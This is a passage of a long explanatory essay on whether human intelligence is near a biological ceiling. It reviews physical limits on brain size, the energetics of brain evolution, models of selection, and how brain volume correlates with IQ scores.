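The calculation places the human brain close to the best compromise because its two delays are about equal and each lasts about as long as a spike. But a spike takes 1 to 2 milliseconds, not 10. The diameters of the two extreme brains are also wrong, since the cube-root rule gives 0.6 centimetres and about 460 metres. The diameter error matters little because both brains are slow either way.

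A bigger problem is that, by the same formulas, the total delay is shortest at about 900 connections per neuron, not where its two parts are equal. There it falls from 17.5 milliseconds to just under 15. That brain would hold as many memories as ours but measure only 4.5 centimetres across. The count of paths is also wrong because it assigns 10,000 connections to every synapse, or 5 × 10^18 in all. A synapse is itself a single connection, so a brain with 10^15 synapses has 10^15 connections.

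Cochrane and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out whether a system uses smart algorithms to choose its response. By this definition, two people with equally large and fast brains are equally intelligent, even if only one of them has learned to reason with algebra. The definition also ranks an elephant above a person. If synapses are about as dense in both brains, the elephant has roughly three times as many memories and takes 1.4 times as long to reach them, so it counts as about twice as intelligent.

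Robert Barton, an anthropologist at Durham, raised a related objection when the work appeared in New Scientist. According to *Brain Not Evolving Any Time Soon* (1997), a Reuters story that Mitchell Porter posted to a mailing list, Barton said that processing information need not involve the whole brain and that new or more specialised structures might evolve. Elephant brains are evidence for his view, since nearly all of their extra neurons are in the cerebellum.

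### Does quadrupling the brain gain only 25 per cent?

Cochrane and colleagues' best-known result is that a brain four times as large would be only 25 per cent more intelligent. They reason that axons with four times the volume carry signals twice as fast, while the brain becomes 4^(1/3), or 1.59, times as wide. Signals travel 1.59 times as far at twice the speed, so their travel time falls by a factor of 1.26.

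The fourfold increase does not follow from the argument given for it. The argument starts from the length constant, the distance over which a voltage change fades along an axon. This is proportional to the square root of the membrane's resistance divided by the core's resistance. Doubling the axon's width halves the membrane's resistance and quarters the core's, so the length constant rises by a factor of only 1.4. Doubling the length constant takes four times the width and 16 times the volume. Signals would then travel twice as fast but take 26 per cent longer to arrive, because the brain would be 2.5 times as wide.

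The fourfold figure is nevertheless right for myelinated axons, and *How the flow and processing of information shapes the cerebrum* (de Lussanet, 2015) uses the same relationship between speed and volume for white matter. The 25 per cent gain is therefore a fair estimate for a brain whose axons are all myelinated, although Cochrane and colleagues support it with the wrong physics. They also assume that white matter fills 90 per cent of the brain, when it fills about 35 per cent.

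Keeping the number of neurons fixed limits the result more, because all of the added volume then goes into thicker axons. If it went into more neurons and synapses of the usual kind, the brain would have four times as many memories, and signals would take 1.59 times as long to cross it. It would compare about 2.5 times as many memories in a given time, which is a gain of about 150 per cent by Cochrane and colleagues' own definition.

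If the formula accounts only for thicker axons, it has no maximum. The speed of comparison grows as the sixth root of volume, so doubling it would take 64 times the volume. Cochrane and colleagues get a maximum by adding blood vessels, which they say fill 7 per cent of the brain now and would fill 14 per cent if its size doubled. With this correction, a brain four times today's volume would do 15 per cent better than today's, and one eight times the volume would do 12 per cent worse.

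However, in their own model of blood supply, the vessels' share doubles each time the brain's *diameter* doubles, which multiplies its volume by eight. At four times the volume, the share would be about 11 per cent. If the vessels simply displace other tissue, the gain would keep rising until it peaked at about 56 per cent, when the brain was about 100 times its present volume. The maximum therefore depends on whether "size" means volume or diameter, though this calculation isn't a forecast of what such a brain could do.

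Cochrane and colleagues also give two estimates of how far humans are from the maximum. They varied the number of connections from 2 to 100,000 and the speed of axons from 1 to 400 metres per second. They found a broad plateau, with humans 20 to 30 per cent below the best point, which lay at about twice the present brain volume. That would make the best brain 25 to 43 per cent better than ours. In their conclusions, they instead place humans "within 10 - 20%" of the absolute maximum, which would make the best brain 11 to 25 per cent better. They don't explain the difference. The press used the more pessimistic range, and The Independent reported in 1997 that people could improve their data processing by 20 per cent at most.

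Cochrane and colleagues also argue that genetic engineering could not make a "significant (ten-fold)" difference, because it would have to improve axons, synapses, spikes and cooling at once. Ruling out a tenfold gain is much easier than ruling out a twofold one, so this argument doesn't support their final claim that any gains from drugs or genes will be minimal.

### Could a bigger brain stay cool?

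A larger brain might overheat because it makes more heat and has less surface for its volume. Blood carries most of the heat away from deep inside the brain, and the body can cool blood elsewhere, so Cochrane and colleagues asked how much blood a larger brain would need.

They found that neither the heart nor blood pressure is likely to be a limit. Whale hearts pump far more blood than ours. Each further level of branching in the arteries adds less drag than the one before, so the pressure lost to drag stays below 7.2 kilopascals however large the brain becomes, and a human heart produces about 13. The space blood vessels take up is the tighter limit. At eight times the brain's present diameter, vessels would fill about half the skull, leaving room for about 250 times the present volume of working tissue. They concluded that heat alone would not restrict the brain until it had at least ten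 times its present diameter.

Hofman cites this result as ten times the brain's present *size*, but the result is for width. Readers who take size to mean volume will underestimate the limit by a factor of 100, because a brain ten times as wide has 1,000 times the volume. The slip doesn't affect his argument, since even ten times the volume is well beyond the other limits he discusses.

Karbowski reached a similar conclusion by calculating the brain's temperature directly. Deep in a large brain, tissue is warmer than the incoming blood by an amount proportional to the heat produced per cubic centimetre divided by the blood flow per cubic centimetre. Across mammals, both fall at about the same rate as brains get larger, so their ratio hardly changes. He found that mouse and elephant brains have similar thermal properties although they differ in size about ten-thousandfold, and that heat would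 not in principle prevent brains from being heavier than the largest known, which weigh 5 kilograms.

Blood vessels probably also take up less extra space than Cochrane and colleagues assumed. They kept the density of capillaries, the finest vessels, roughly constant. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that blood flow per gram of cortex falls roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of cortical volume, so a cortex eight times as large needs about 30 per cent less blood per gram. Capillaries take up 1 to 2 per cent of the cortex in small and large brains alike. They limit how much energy a cubic millimetre of tissue can receive, and therefore how many working synapses it can hold, but this limit applies to brains of any size.

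Cooling may have mattered more in the past. Hofman mentions a proposal by the anthropologist Dean Falk that our ancestors evolved a network of veins that cooled the head and allowed the brain to grow. Karbowski's result makes this extra cooling look less necessary, at least under normal conditions. He allows that the margin against overheating would be narrower in hot surroundings, where the blood is warmer.

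### Hofman's peak

Hofman's argument depends on the proportions of the brain. Among monkeys, apes and humans, he found that the cortex's gray matter grows as the 0.985 power of total brain volume and its white matter as the 1.241 power. Everything else, including the cerebellum and the brain stem, gets whatever is left:

*S* = *V* − *aV*^0.985 − *bV*^1.241

Here *V* is the volume of the brain, *S* is the volume outside the cortex and its white matter, which Hofman calls the subcortical volume, and *a* and *b* are constants. As the brain grows, *S* rises at first. But white matter grows faster than the brain as a whole, so eventually each added cubic centimetre of brain comes with more than a cubic centimetre of cortex and white matter, and *S* shrinks. Hofman calculates that *S* peaks at 366 cubic centimetres, when the brain's volume is 3,575 cubic centimetres, and falls to zero when the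 brain reaches about 8,750.

His exponents and the position of the peak are enough to work out the rest of the curve, in cubic centimetres:

| Whole brain | Cortical gray matter | Cortical white matter | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (human) | 630 | 510 | 260 |
| 3,575 | 1,590 | 1,620 | 366 |
| 6,150 | 2,720 | 3,170 | 260 |
| 8,750 | 3,840 | 4,910 | 0 |

The arithmetic is sound, but Hofman treats the peak in subcortical volume as the peak in processing power. Earlier in the same review, he treats the complexity of the cortex's circuits as a measure of intelligence, and in his model the cortex keeps growing after the peak. A brain of 6,150 cubic centimetres would have more than four times our cortical gray matter and as much of everything else as we have. It is hard to see why such a brain should have passed its limit when ours has not.

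Hofman's reason is that very large brains may become worse at integrating what their neurons do, even as they gain cortical neurons. That could be true, since the cortex depends on other regions to relay signals and control movement. But he doesn't estimate how much subcortical tissue a given amount of cortex needs. The cortex with its white matter makes up about 40 per cent of a mouse's brain and about 80 per cent of a human's, so the share left for everything else is two-thirds smaller in humans, with no sign that thinking has suffered.

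The cerebellum is the subcortical region most likely to matter to intelligence. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites a study in which cerebellum size relative to body size best tracked the evolution of general intelligence in primates. But if the cerebellum matters that much, evolution could enlarge it instead of following Hofman's trend, and may already have done so. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* reports that the cerebellum grew relative to the rest of the brain on the branch leading to apes. *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species* found no statistical evidence that apes have relatively large cerebella, although its data were too weak to rule out a small difference.

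The position of the peak is also uncertain, because it lies far beyond the primate data. If the human volumes are held fixed, varying the white matter exponent within its published margin of 0.020 either way puts the peak between about 3,100 and 4,200 cubic centimetres. The comparison of 18 monkeys and apes found that white matter grows as the 1.18 power of gray matter, which would put the peak at about 9,000. The margin on that estimate is wide enough to include Hofman's value, so present data cannot settle where the peak is.

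### Why "nearly reached"?

Hofman first made his "nearly reached" claim in *Brain evolution in hominids* (2001) and repeated it in 2014. Yet his limit is two to three times our present brain volume. He puts humans at about two-thirds of the maximum, but that figure is for subcortical tissue alone. Our total brain volume is only about 40 per cent of the volume at which subcortical tissue peaks.

The human lineage took about 2.5 million years to triple its brain from about the size of a chimpanzee's. Growing from 1,400 to 3,575 cubic centimetres would multiply brain size by 2.6, nearly as much as that expansion, and would take about another two million years at the same average pace. Most readers will take "near the limit" to mean that little improvement is left, although this gap could be called near on the scale of mammalian evolution.

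Hofman cites the BT calculation next to his own. It seems closer to supporting the claim that humans are near the limit, because its optimal brain is at most 43 per cent better than the present one. But that optimum is at twice our brain volume, while Hofman's is at more than two and a half times, and the two calculations maximise different quantities. Hofman also concedes that his extrapolation assumes the brain's present plan continues, and that new structures or more specialised areas might evolve.

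### Can the folds keep up?

Hofman describes one more limit, from a 1984 model by Prothero and Sundsten of how the cortex folds. Large brains fit their cortex in by folding it into ridges called gyri. Every long fibre that enters or leaves a gyrus must pass through its base, which Prothero and Sundsten called the gyral window. Adding folds makes the ridges, and therefore their windows, narrower.

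In the model, the total area of the windows is largest at a brain volume of 2,800 cubic centimetres, twice ours. A larger brain would have more cortex but less room for the fibres that connect it, so each patch of cortex would have fewer or thinner long fibres. Hofman expects this to reduce integration and slow responses.

This argument is more direct than the one from subcortical volume, because the window limits communication between parts of the cortex. But larger primate brains already have sparser links between areas, so a further decline need not cancel the benefit of more cortex. De Lussanet also disputes the model itself, listing it among folding theories that he says make vague predictions, rely on circular reasoning or contain serious errors. He gives the elephant's cerebrum (the cortex and the white matter beneath it) a volume of 2.5 litres and the sperm whale's about 60 per cent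 more. An elephant's whole brain weighs 4.4 kilograms, so brains well beyond 2,800 cubic centimetres can work, but this is not evidence of how well a primate brain of that size would think.

### What neuroscientists told Scientific American

Most of the neuroscientists Douglas Fox asked for his 2011 article in Scientific American described trade-offs, not a maximum. Laughlin doubted that there was a hard limit but expected diminishing returns, at least from adding brain cells. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, shared that expectation and noted that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster.

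Karbowski gave the example of the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two hemispheres. If it grew enough to keep them as well connected as in a smaller brain, and its axons thickened enough to prevent longer delays, it would push the hemispheres so far apart that the added distance would cancel the improvement. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, argued that large brains have many specialised areas to cope with poor connections, and that these areas are not themselves a sign of greater intelligence.

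Gerhard Roth came closest to saying that brains have no room left to improve. He pointed out that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic arrangement in their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events, although their brains look very different. Fox took this convergence as a sign that the design may be mature. Heinrich Reichert, a neurobiologist at Basel, added that evolution has to work with existing parts. But the maturity of a circuit is weak evidence about how many copies of it a brain can usefully have. If the basic arrangement has been the same since long before apes existed, it did not stop some apes from becoming much smarter than others.

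Someone in a LessWrong discussion of Fox's article asked why the same arguments would not apply to a chimpanzee. They would, because chimpanzee axons obey the same physics. By Cochrane and colleagues' sixth-root rule, going from a chimpanzee's 450-gram brain to a human's 1,500-gram brain should make an animal only 22 per cent more intelligent. The predicted gain is so small because the rule counts only faster signals in an unchanged network, while our ancestors also gained several times as many neurons. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, Fox's 2015 update of the article, adds Herculano-Houzel's view that other apes ran short of calories.

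The calculations support diminishing returns for a brain that grows without changing its design. Neither shows that returns reach zero near the present human size, or how much a brain could gain by reorganising as it grew.

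## Did evolution stop at the best affordable brain or the best possible one?

Our ancestors' brains grew for millions of years and then stopped. They may have stopped at a fitness optimum far below the physical maximum, or at one close to it. A small model shows why we can't tell which from brain size alone.

Suppose an animal gains *a* ln *N* surviving offspring from having *N* neurons and loses *cN*. Each doubling of the neurons adds the same gain, about 0.69*a*, but the loss is twice that of the previous doubling. One extra neuron adds about *a*/*N* offspring and removes *c*, so selection favours more neurons until *N* = *a*/*c*. If each neuron removed half as many offspring, the best number would double to 2*a*/*c*, even though the neurons worked as before.

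This version has no physical maximum. To add one, suppose that each neuron also slows the others a little, which takes *bN* off the benefit. Capability then peaks at *a*/*b* neurons, but selection stops earlier, at *a*/(*b* + *c*). A neuron count depends only on the sum of *b* and *c*, so two species with the same count could be at very different distances from their physical maximum. They would differ in how much their brains grew if neurons became cheaper:

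| Physical maximum, relative to the present number of neurons | Growth if the cost of a neuron halved |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5% |
| 2 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 82% |
| No maximum | 100% |

Nobody can rerun human evolution with cheaper neurons. But our ancestors' food supply did change, and biologists have bred fish for larger brains.

### How our ancestors fed a larger brain

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, the idea that our ancestors offset the energy use of a larger brain with a smaller gut. Aiello's *Brains and guts in human evolution* gives figures for a 65-kilogram person. The brain uses 14.6 watts, compared with 3 watts in an average mammal of that size, yet the whole body uses no more energy at rest than such a mammal's. Compared with a typical primate of our weight, we have 850 grams more brain and 781 grams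 less gut. A kilogram of brain uses 11.2 watts and a kilogram of gut uses 12.2, so the extra brain uses about 9.5 watts and the smaller gut saves about the same amount.

A small gut needs food that is easy to digest, such as meat, oily seeds and sugary fruit. Aiello argues that better food allowed the brain to grow, regardless of what made a larger brain useful. In the model, better food lowers *c*.

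*Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) tested the hypothesis that larger brains evolved in exchange for smaller guts or other organs that use a lot of energy. Across 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and after controlling for fat-free body mass, species with larger brains did not have smaller guts or less of any other such organ. They did have less fat, which suggests that a large brain and a store of fat are alternative defences against starvation. The researchers considered the hypothesis refuted, but that conclusion is too strong for humans, because one lineage could have made the trade without the pattern holding across mammals. Aiello told Live Science, in *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, that the explanation could combine a smaller gut, more body fat, our way of walking and other factors.

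People also use more energy than other apes. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016) reports that, after adjusting for body size and activity, humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos. At a common estimate of 6 billionths of a kilocalorie per neuron per day, the roughly 58 billion neurons we have beyond a chimpanzee's would need about 350 kilocalories a day. The extra energy could cover that without any saving from a smaller gut.

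The time available for eating can also limit an ape's brain. In 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* that great apes can support a large body or a large number of neurons on raw food, but not both. Their model used data from ten primates that eat mostly plants. The calories an animal gathers per hour grow as the 0.526 power of its body mass, but the calories it needs grow as the 0.75 power. The feeding time it needs therefore grows as the 0.224 power, so doubling an ape's mass adds about 17 per cent. On this view our ancestors probably escaped the limit by cooking, which makes food yield more energy.

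Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, replaced the rule for calories per hour with a fixed rate that depends on how well a species forages. Apart from a small correction for the weight of the brain, their equation is

*HQ* = 103*M*^0.75 + (6 × 10^-9)*N*

where *H* is the hours spent foraging each day, *Q* the kilocalories gathered per hour, *M* the body mass in kilograms and *N* the number of neurons. By this equation, a gorilla that shrank from 110 to 100 kilograms would save about 240 kilocalories a day, enough for 40 billion more neurons. A 70-kilogram person with 86 billion neurons would have to forage for 12 hours a day at 250 kilocalories an hour, or 6 hours at 500. With only a chimpanzee's number of neurons, the same person would save about 85 minutes a day at the lower rate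 and 40 at the higher one. Better foraging therefore makes far more difference than a smaller brain.

Cornélio and colleagues also doubt that cooking started the growth of the brain. *Homo ergaster*, which appeared about 1.9 million years ago, already had a brain of 800 to 880 cubic centimetres, but the earliest strong evidence of controlled fire is about 790,000 years old. In their own experiment, mice got no more energy from cooked beef than from raw. Old fires leave poor traces, so earlier cooking is still possible. Either way, food limited brain size. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, a 2026 review, adds a feedback in which larger brains made more complex foraging possible and the better diet fed larger brains. In the model, such a feedback makes each neuron easier to feed as the brain grows, so growth can continue well past the original optimum.

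Australopithecines, the earlier upright apes, had brains of about 470 cubic centimetres, so brain size rose by at least 70 per cent at around the time that diets improved. In the table above, brain size responds that strongly only when it starts far below its physical maximum. Large brains may also have become more useful over the same period, but the increase is still good evidence that australopithecine brains were well short of the maximum. It is much weaker evidence about our own, because plentiful food is too recent for selection to have shown how modern human brains would respond.

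### Breeding fish for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues bred the large-brained and small-brained guppies whose neurons other researchers later counted, selecting for brain size relative to body size. According to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, the two sets of lines differed by 9 per cent after two generations. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* reports a difference of 15.4 per cent by the fifth generation, with 11.9 per cent more neurons in the large-brained lines.

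The large-brained females were better at learning numbers, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. Wild guppies evidently had enough genetic variation to evolve larger brains, so a lack of variation did not keep their brains small. The loss of offspring is a much better explanation, and the model predicts such a loss for an animal pushed past its optimum.

The evidence on learning is less clear. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation against Healy and Rowe, who had questioned whether the test showed that larger-brained fish learn better. In a later experiment, 96 females from the seventh generation did a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and brain size did not predict how they went about learning it. It is also hard to determine how much extra energy larger brains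 need. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) found no difference between the lines in appetite or digestive efficiency, so the large-brained fish did not make up for their smaller guts in either way.

Selection can also favour smaller brains. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* reports that two kinds of rodent have smaller brains high in the mountains than lower down, which is consistent with the brain being harder to supply with oxygen and fuel at altitude. Brains in our own genus also shrank, or at least did not always grow. *From fossils to mind* notes that two late species, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, had less than half our brain mass.

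### Does childbirth limit the brain?

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued that walking upright favours a narrow pelvis. He called this conflict the obstetrical dilemma. The usual version of the theory is that human babies are born early, while their heads still fit, and that their brains do most of their growing after birth. *Take it to the limit* reports that a human newborn's brain is 28 per cent of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43 per cent in other primates.

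Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed instead that pregnancy ends when the mother cannot supply energy any faster. *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties* summarises their case. Human pregnancies are longer, and babies larger, than expected for an ape of our size. Anna Warrener and colleagues found that women's wider pelvises do not make walking less efficient, which weakens the idea that upright walking keeps the pelvis narrow.

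Others have defended the dilemma. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* accepts that human pregnancy is not cut short, but argues that the length of pregnancy is a separate issue from the fit of the baby's head. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* points out that mothers' sustained energy use peaks during breastfeeding, not pregnancy. This poses a problem for Dunsworth's explanation, because a woman who can later use more energy may not have reached her limit at birth. *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy*, a 2026 review, treats both the pelvis and the mother's metabolism as limits on the timing of birth.

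Which explanation is right matters little for a ceiling on adult intelligence, because both concern limits on the size of a newborn's head, and the brain can keep growing after birth. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* simulated births through the pelvises of australopithecines and concluded that they could not have delivered babies whose brains were as large a share of adult size as those of newborn apes. If so, the tight fit between head and pelvis is older than most of the evolutionary growth of the human brain and did not stop it. An adult brain twice the present size could grow from a newborn's brain of the present size, which would then be 14 per cent of the adult's. This would require longer or faster growth after birth, and the infant would need more food and care.

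### Simulating the growth of the human brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a much more detailed version of the trade between benefits and costs. Their model follows a female who divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The brain acquires and stores skills, and skills bring in energy through four kinds of challenge:

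- finding food alone
- finding food with a partner
- competing with another individual
- competing as a pair against another pair

González-Forero and Gardner took their figure for the brain's upkeep from measurements, then tried every mixture of challenges to see which gave adult brains and bodies of the right size.

The mix of challenges that best matched our species was about 60 per cent solitary, 30 per cent cooperative and 10 per cent competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. Cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on a partner's skills instead of spending energy on a larger brain of her own. Frequent competition could set off an arms race, but this often collapsed because energy became so hard to win from skilled rivals that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile. Brains reached human size only if individuals kept benefiting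 from learning as skills accumulated. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible by giving young people a large stock of knowledge to learn from.

The simulated brain weighed 1.28 kilograms, close to the real average for women. Skill in the model is proportional to brain mass, so a 2-kilogram brain would hold 57 per cent more skill. The model has no wiring delays or limits on axon width, yet brain growth still stops at the human size. Energy demands alone are therefore enough to explain the stop, but the result does not show that they caused it, because González-Forero and Gardner chose the mixture of challenges, and the rate at which learning brings benefits, to fit each species.

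The successor model, in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), went further by following evolution step by step. In this model, selection acts directly only on fertility, measured by the number of egg follicles ready for ovulation. Genes that put more energy into a child's brain spread because they also lead to more follicles in adulthood. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) calls the human brain a by-product of selection for something else. An earlier study by other researchers had concluded that selection must have favoured brain size itself, but it assumed that selection on other traits did not matter.

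The by-product claim still allows for an optimum. González-Forero finds no peak in fitness when only brain size varies, but his simulated brain stops growing when no available change in how a body divides its energy would increase reproduction. The result is the best brain the body can supply with energy, given how bodies develop, and not the best possible one. The simulation also simplifies by having females reproduce by cloning and keeping survival constant. Its outcome depends on the starting point, so under the conditions that produce a human-sized brain, the brain can collapse instead if the ancestors had small bodies.

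### If a better brain is possible, why don't we have it?

Anyone who thinks the human brain could be improved has to answer this question, which Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) called the evolutionary optimality challenge in *The Wisdom of Nature*. They allow three kinds of answer, each with a counterpart in the model.

The trade-offs that limited brain size may have changed. A larger brain once meant more food to find, a riskier birth and a longer dependent childhood, but people in rich countries now have plenty of food, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy would pass the challenge, because its main drawback, the need for more food, is now easy to meet. A drug that let people sleep less might not pass, since sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

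People may also value different things in a brain than selection favors. If the goal is capability rather than offspring, the best number of neurons in the model is *a*/*b* instead of *a*/(*b* + *c*), with the same values of *a*, *b* and *c*. Bostrom and Sandberg argue more generally that a brain could be perfectly adapted and still not be the one its owner would choose.

The last possibility is that evolution could not build the better version. No animal makes computer chips, however useful they might be. Evolution can also get stuck, as it may have done with the human appendix. A smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed, so selection works against shrinking it, although having none might be better. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), an update of the original chapter, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe warn against using this answer too freely. If evolution could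 have reached the same ability by another route, we still need to explain why it did not.

Even an improvement that passes the challenge can have hidden drawbacks, because more of an ability is not always better. For example, a berry picker who gathers a share 1 − e^(−*t*/10) of a patch in *t* minutes and then walks 10 minutes to the next one does best by leaving after about 11.5 minutes. If a drug made her concentrate on each patch for twice as long, she would collect 14 per cent fewer berries per hour. Drugs that improve attention seem to have limits of this kind. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance in people with lower IQs but not in those with higher ones.

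Improving one ability can also harm another. Suppose two abilities share a brain's neurons equally, and an ability with *n* neurons brings a benefit of *a* ln *n*. Moving a tenth of one ability's neurons to the other gains 0.095*a* and loses 0.105*a*, so the animal is slightly worse off. This is a good reason to expect side effects from drugs that shift the balance between kinds of thinking, but not to expect a ceiling, because giving both abilities a tenth more neurons would raise the total benefit by 0.19*a*, before counting the extra food the larger brain would need.

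### Has human evolution settled at an optimum?

The argument that our brains are at a fitness optimum assumes selection had time to reach one. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation which raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of the population to half of it. They describe the mutation as recessive, but the figure fits a mutation that helps in a single copy, and a truly recessive mutation would take far longer. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, many times longer than people have farmed. Traits that depend on many common variants can change much faster, as the guppies showed.

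Researchers disagree about whether human brains have shrunk recently. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021, from a large collection of skulls, that the human brain shrank about 3,000 years ago, and suggested that people had begun to rely more on knowledge shared across a group. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such reduction. They objected that many of the skulls were recent, leaving too few from around 3,000 years ago to date a change so precisely. If brains did shrink, the optimal size fell, perhaps because sharing knowledge made individual memory less valuable, much as cooperation shrinks brains in González-Forero and Gardner's model. Shrinkage would not be evidence of a physical limit.

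The genetic evidence has also changed. Bostrom and colleagues cite two 2005 papers that reported strong recent selection on genes involved in brain development, with new variants arising about 37,000 and 5,800 years ago. In 2007, some of the same researchers found that these variants were not associated with higher intelligence-test scores. Studies of ancient DNA can now track thousands of variants at once. Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues (2024) compared DNA from more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with that of people alive today, and found that variants now associated with higher test scores and more years of schooling had become more common.

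Akbari and colleagues measured the effects of these variants in modern industrial societies, and they caution that nobody knows which trait selection favoured in the past. Variants now linked to more schooling, for example, must have spread through some other effect. Still, a steady trend in one direction suggests that some of the traits involved had not reached an optimum when farming began, or that farming changed the optimum.

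### Is the first species to build a civilization likely to be at the maximum?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilization. If intelligence rises gradually and civilization follows soon after a species becomes smart enough, the first species to build one should be only just smart enough. It would be a coincidence if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum that neurons allow.

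The timing only partly fits Bostrom's argument. Fossils of our species from about 195,000 years ago already have brains of 1,250 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, but farming is only about 10,000 years old. Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours, averaging about 1.44 kilograms in females against 1.31 in our species, and Neanderthals died out without building a civilization. If brain size is what matters, a species can therefore have a large enough brain for a very long time before it builds a civilization. Human brains had stopped growing before civilization began, so selection had much more time to reach a fitness optimum than Bostrom's argument suggests.

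Even if evolution stopped at such an optimum, a much smarter brain built from neurons might still be possible, but the coincidence argument gives no reliable probability that it is. If the physical maximum is equally likely to lie anywhere between one and ten times our present number of neurons, the chance that it is within 20 per cent of ours is about 2 per cent. If the range runs only from 1 to 1.5 times, the chance is 40 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed range, and the argument about civilization gives no reason to prefer one range over the other.

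## What do differences between people show about room for improvement?

Human brains all use the same kinds of cells and roughly the same amount of power, yet people differ widely in ability. People with slightly larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, which suggests that extra brain tissue is still useful at about the human size.

### How strongly does brain size go with test scores?

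The first researchers to compare brain size on scans with IQ scores, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 college students. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Estimates fell as samples grew. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues pooled the available studies, covering about 8,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24.

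Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, estimated the correlation between brain volume and intelligence again, using 86 studies of more than 26,000 people. They tried many reasonable ways to choose and combine the studies, and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, most of them close to 0.24. They regard even 0.24 as an upper bound, because researchers are more likely to publish strong results. In the 2015 data, the correlation was 0.30 in published reports and 0.17 in unpublished ones.

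Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided this bias by registering their analysis in advance. They used scans of 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a large medical database, and adjusted for sex, age, height and ancestry. The correlation between brain size and test scores was 0.19. The test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and correcting for its unreliability raised the correlation to about 0.25. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, combined four tests into a single measure and found a correlation of 0.276.

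A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume predicts IQ only weakly. People whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average, larger than about 84 per cent of people's, score on average 0.24 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.6 IQ points, and about 40 per cent of them score below the mean. If you pick two people at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher score about 58 per cent of the time. Volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores (the square of 0.24), and everything else, including measurement error, accounts for the other 94 per cent.

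Nave and colleagues estimated that an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume goes with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 IQ points. At that rate, increasing brain volume to 3,575 cubic centimetres, where Hofman's model peaks, would add about 45 points. But the same rate would give a human brain shrunk to the size of a chimpanzee's an IQ of about 80, an ordinary human score, so a trend measured across people cannot be trusted for brains of very different sizes. Nave and colleagues also noticed that the link seemed weaker or absent at the extremes of their sample, but few people have brains that large or small, so this is only a hint that the benefit levels off.

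Differences between the sexes are another reason not to treat brain volume as the main limit. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations. If volume were related to intelligence between the sexes as it is within each sex, men would score about 5 IQ points higher on average, but the actual difference is very small or zero. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections compensate.

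### Does a larger brain cause higher scores?

Children from richer families might have both larger brains and better schools, which would produce a correlation between brain size and test scores even if brain size had no effect. Comparing siblings removes most such differences between families. Earlier sibling studies, with fewer than 100 people each, found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,022 people and found a correlation of 0.18 within families. In a second sample of 2,698 people, the correlation with head circumference was 0.19. Both figures are corrected for unreliable measurement.

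A larger brain could still be a by-product of whatever makes one sibling brighter. Researchers have tested this with gene variants, which are DNA differences between people. If brain size affects intelligence, variants that enlarge the brain should also raise test scores, but variants that raise scores need not enlarge the brain, because they could work in other ways.

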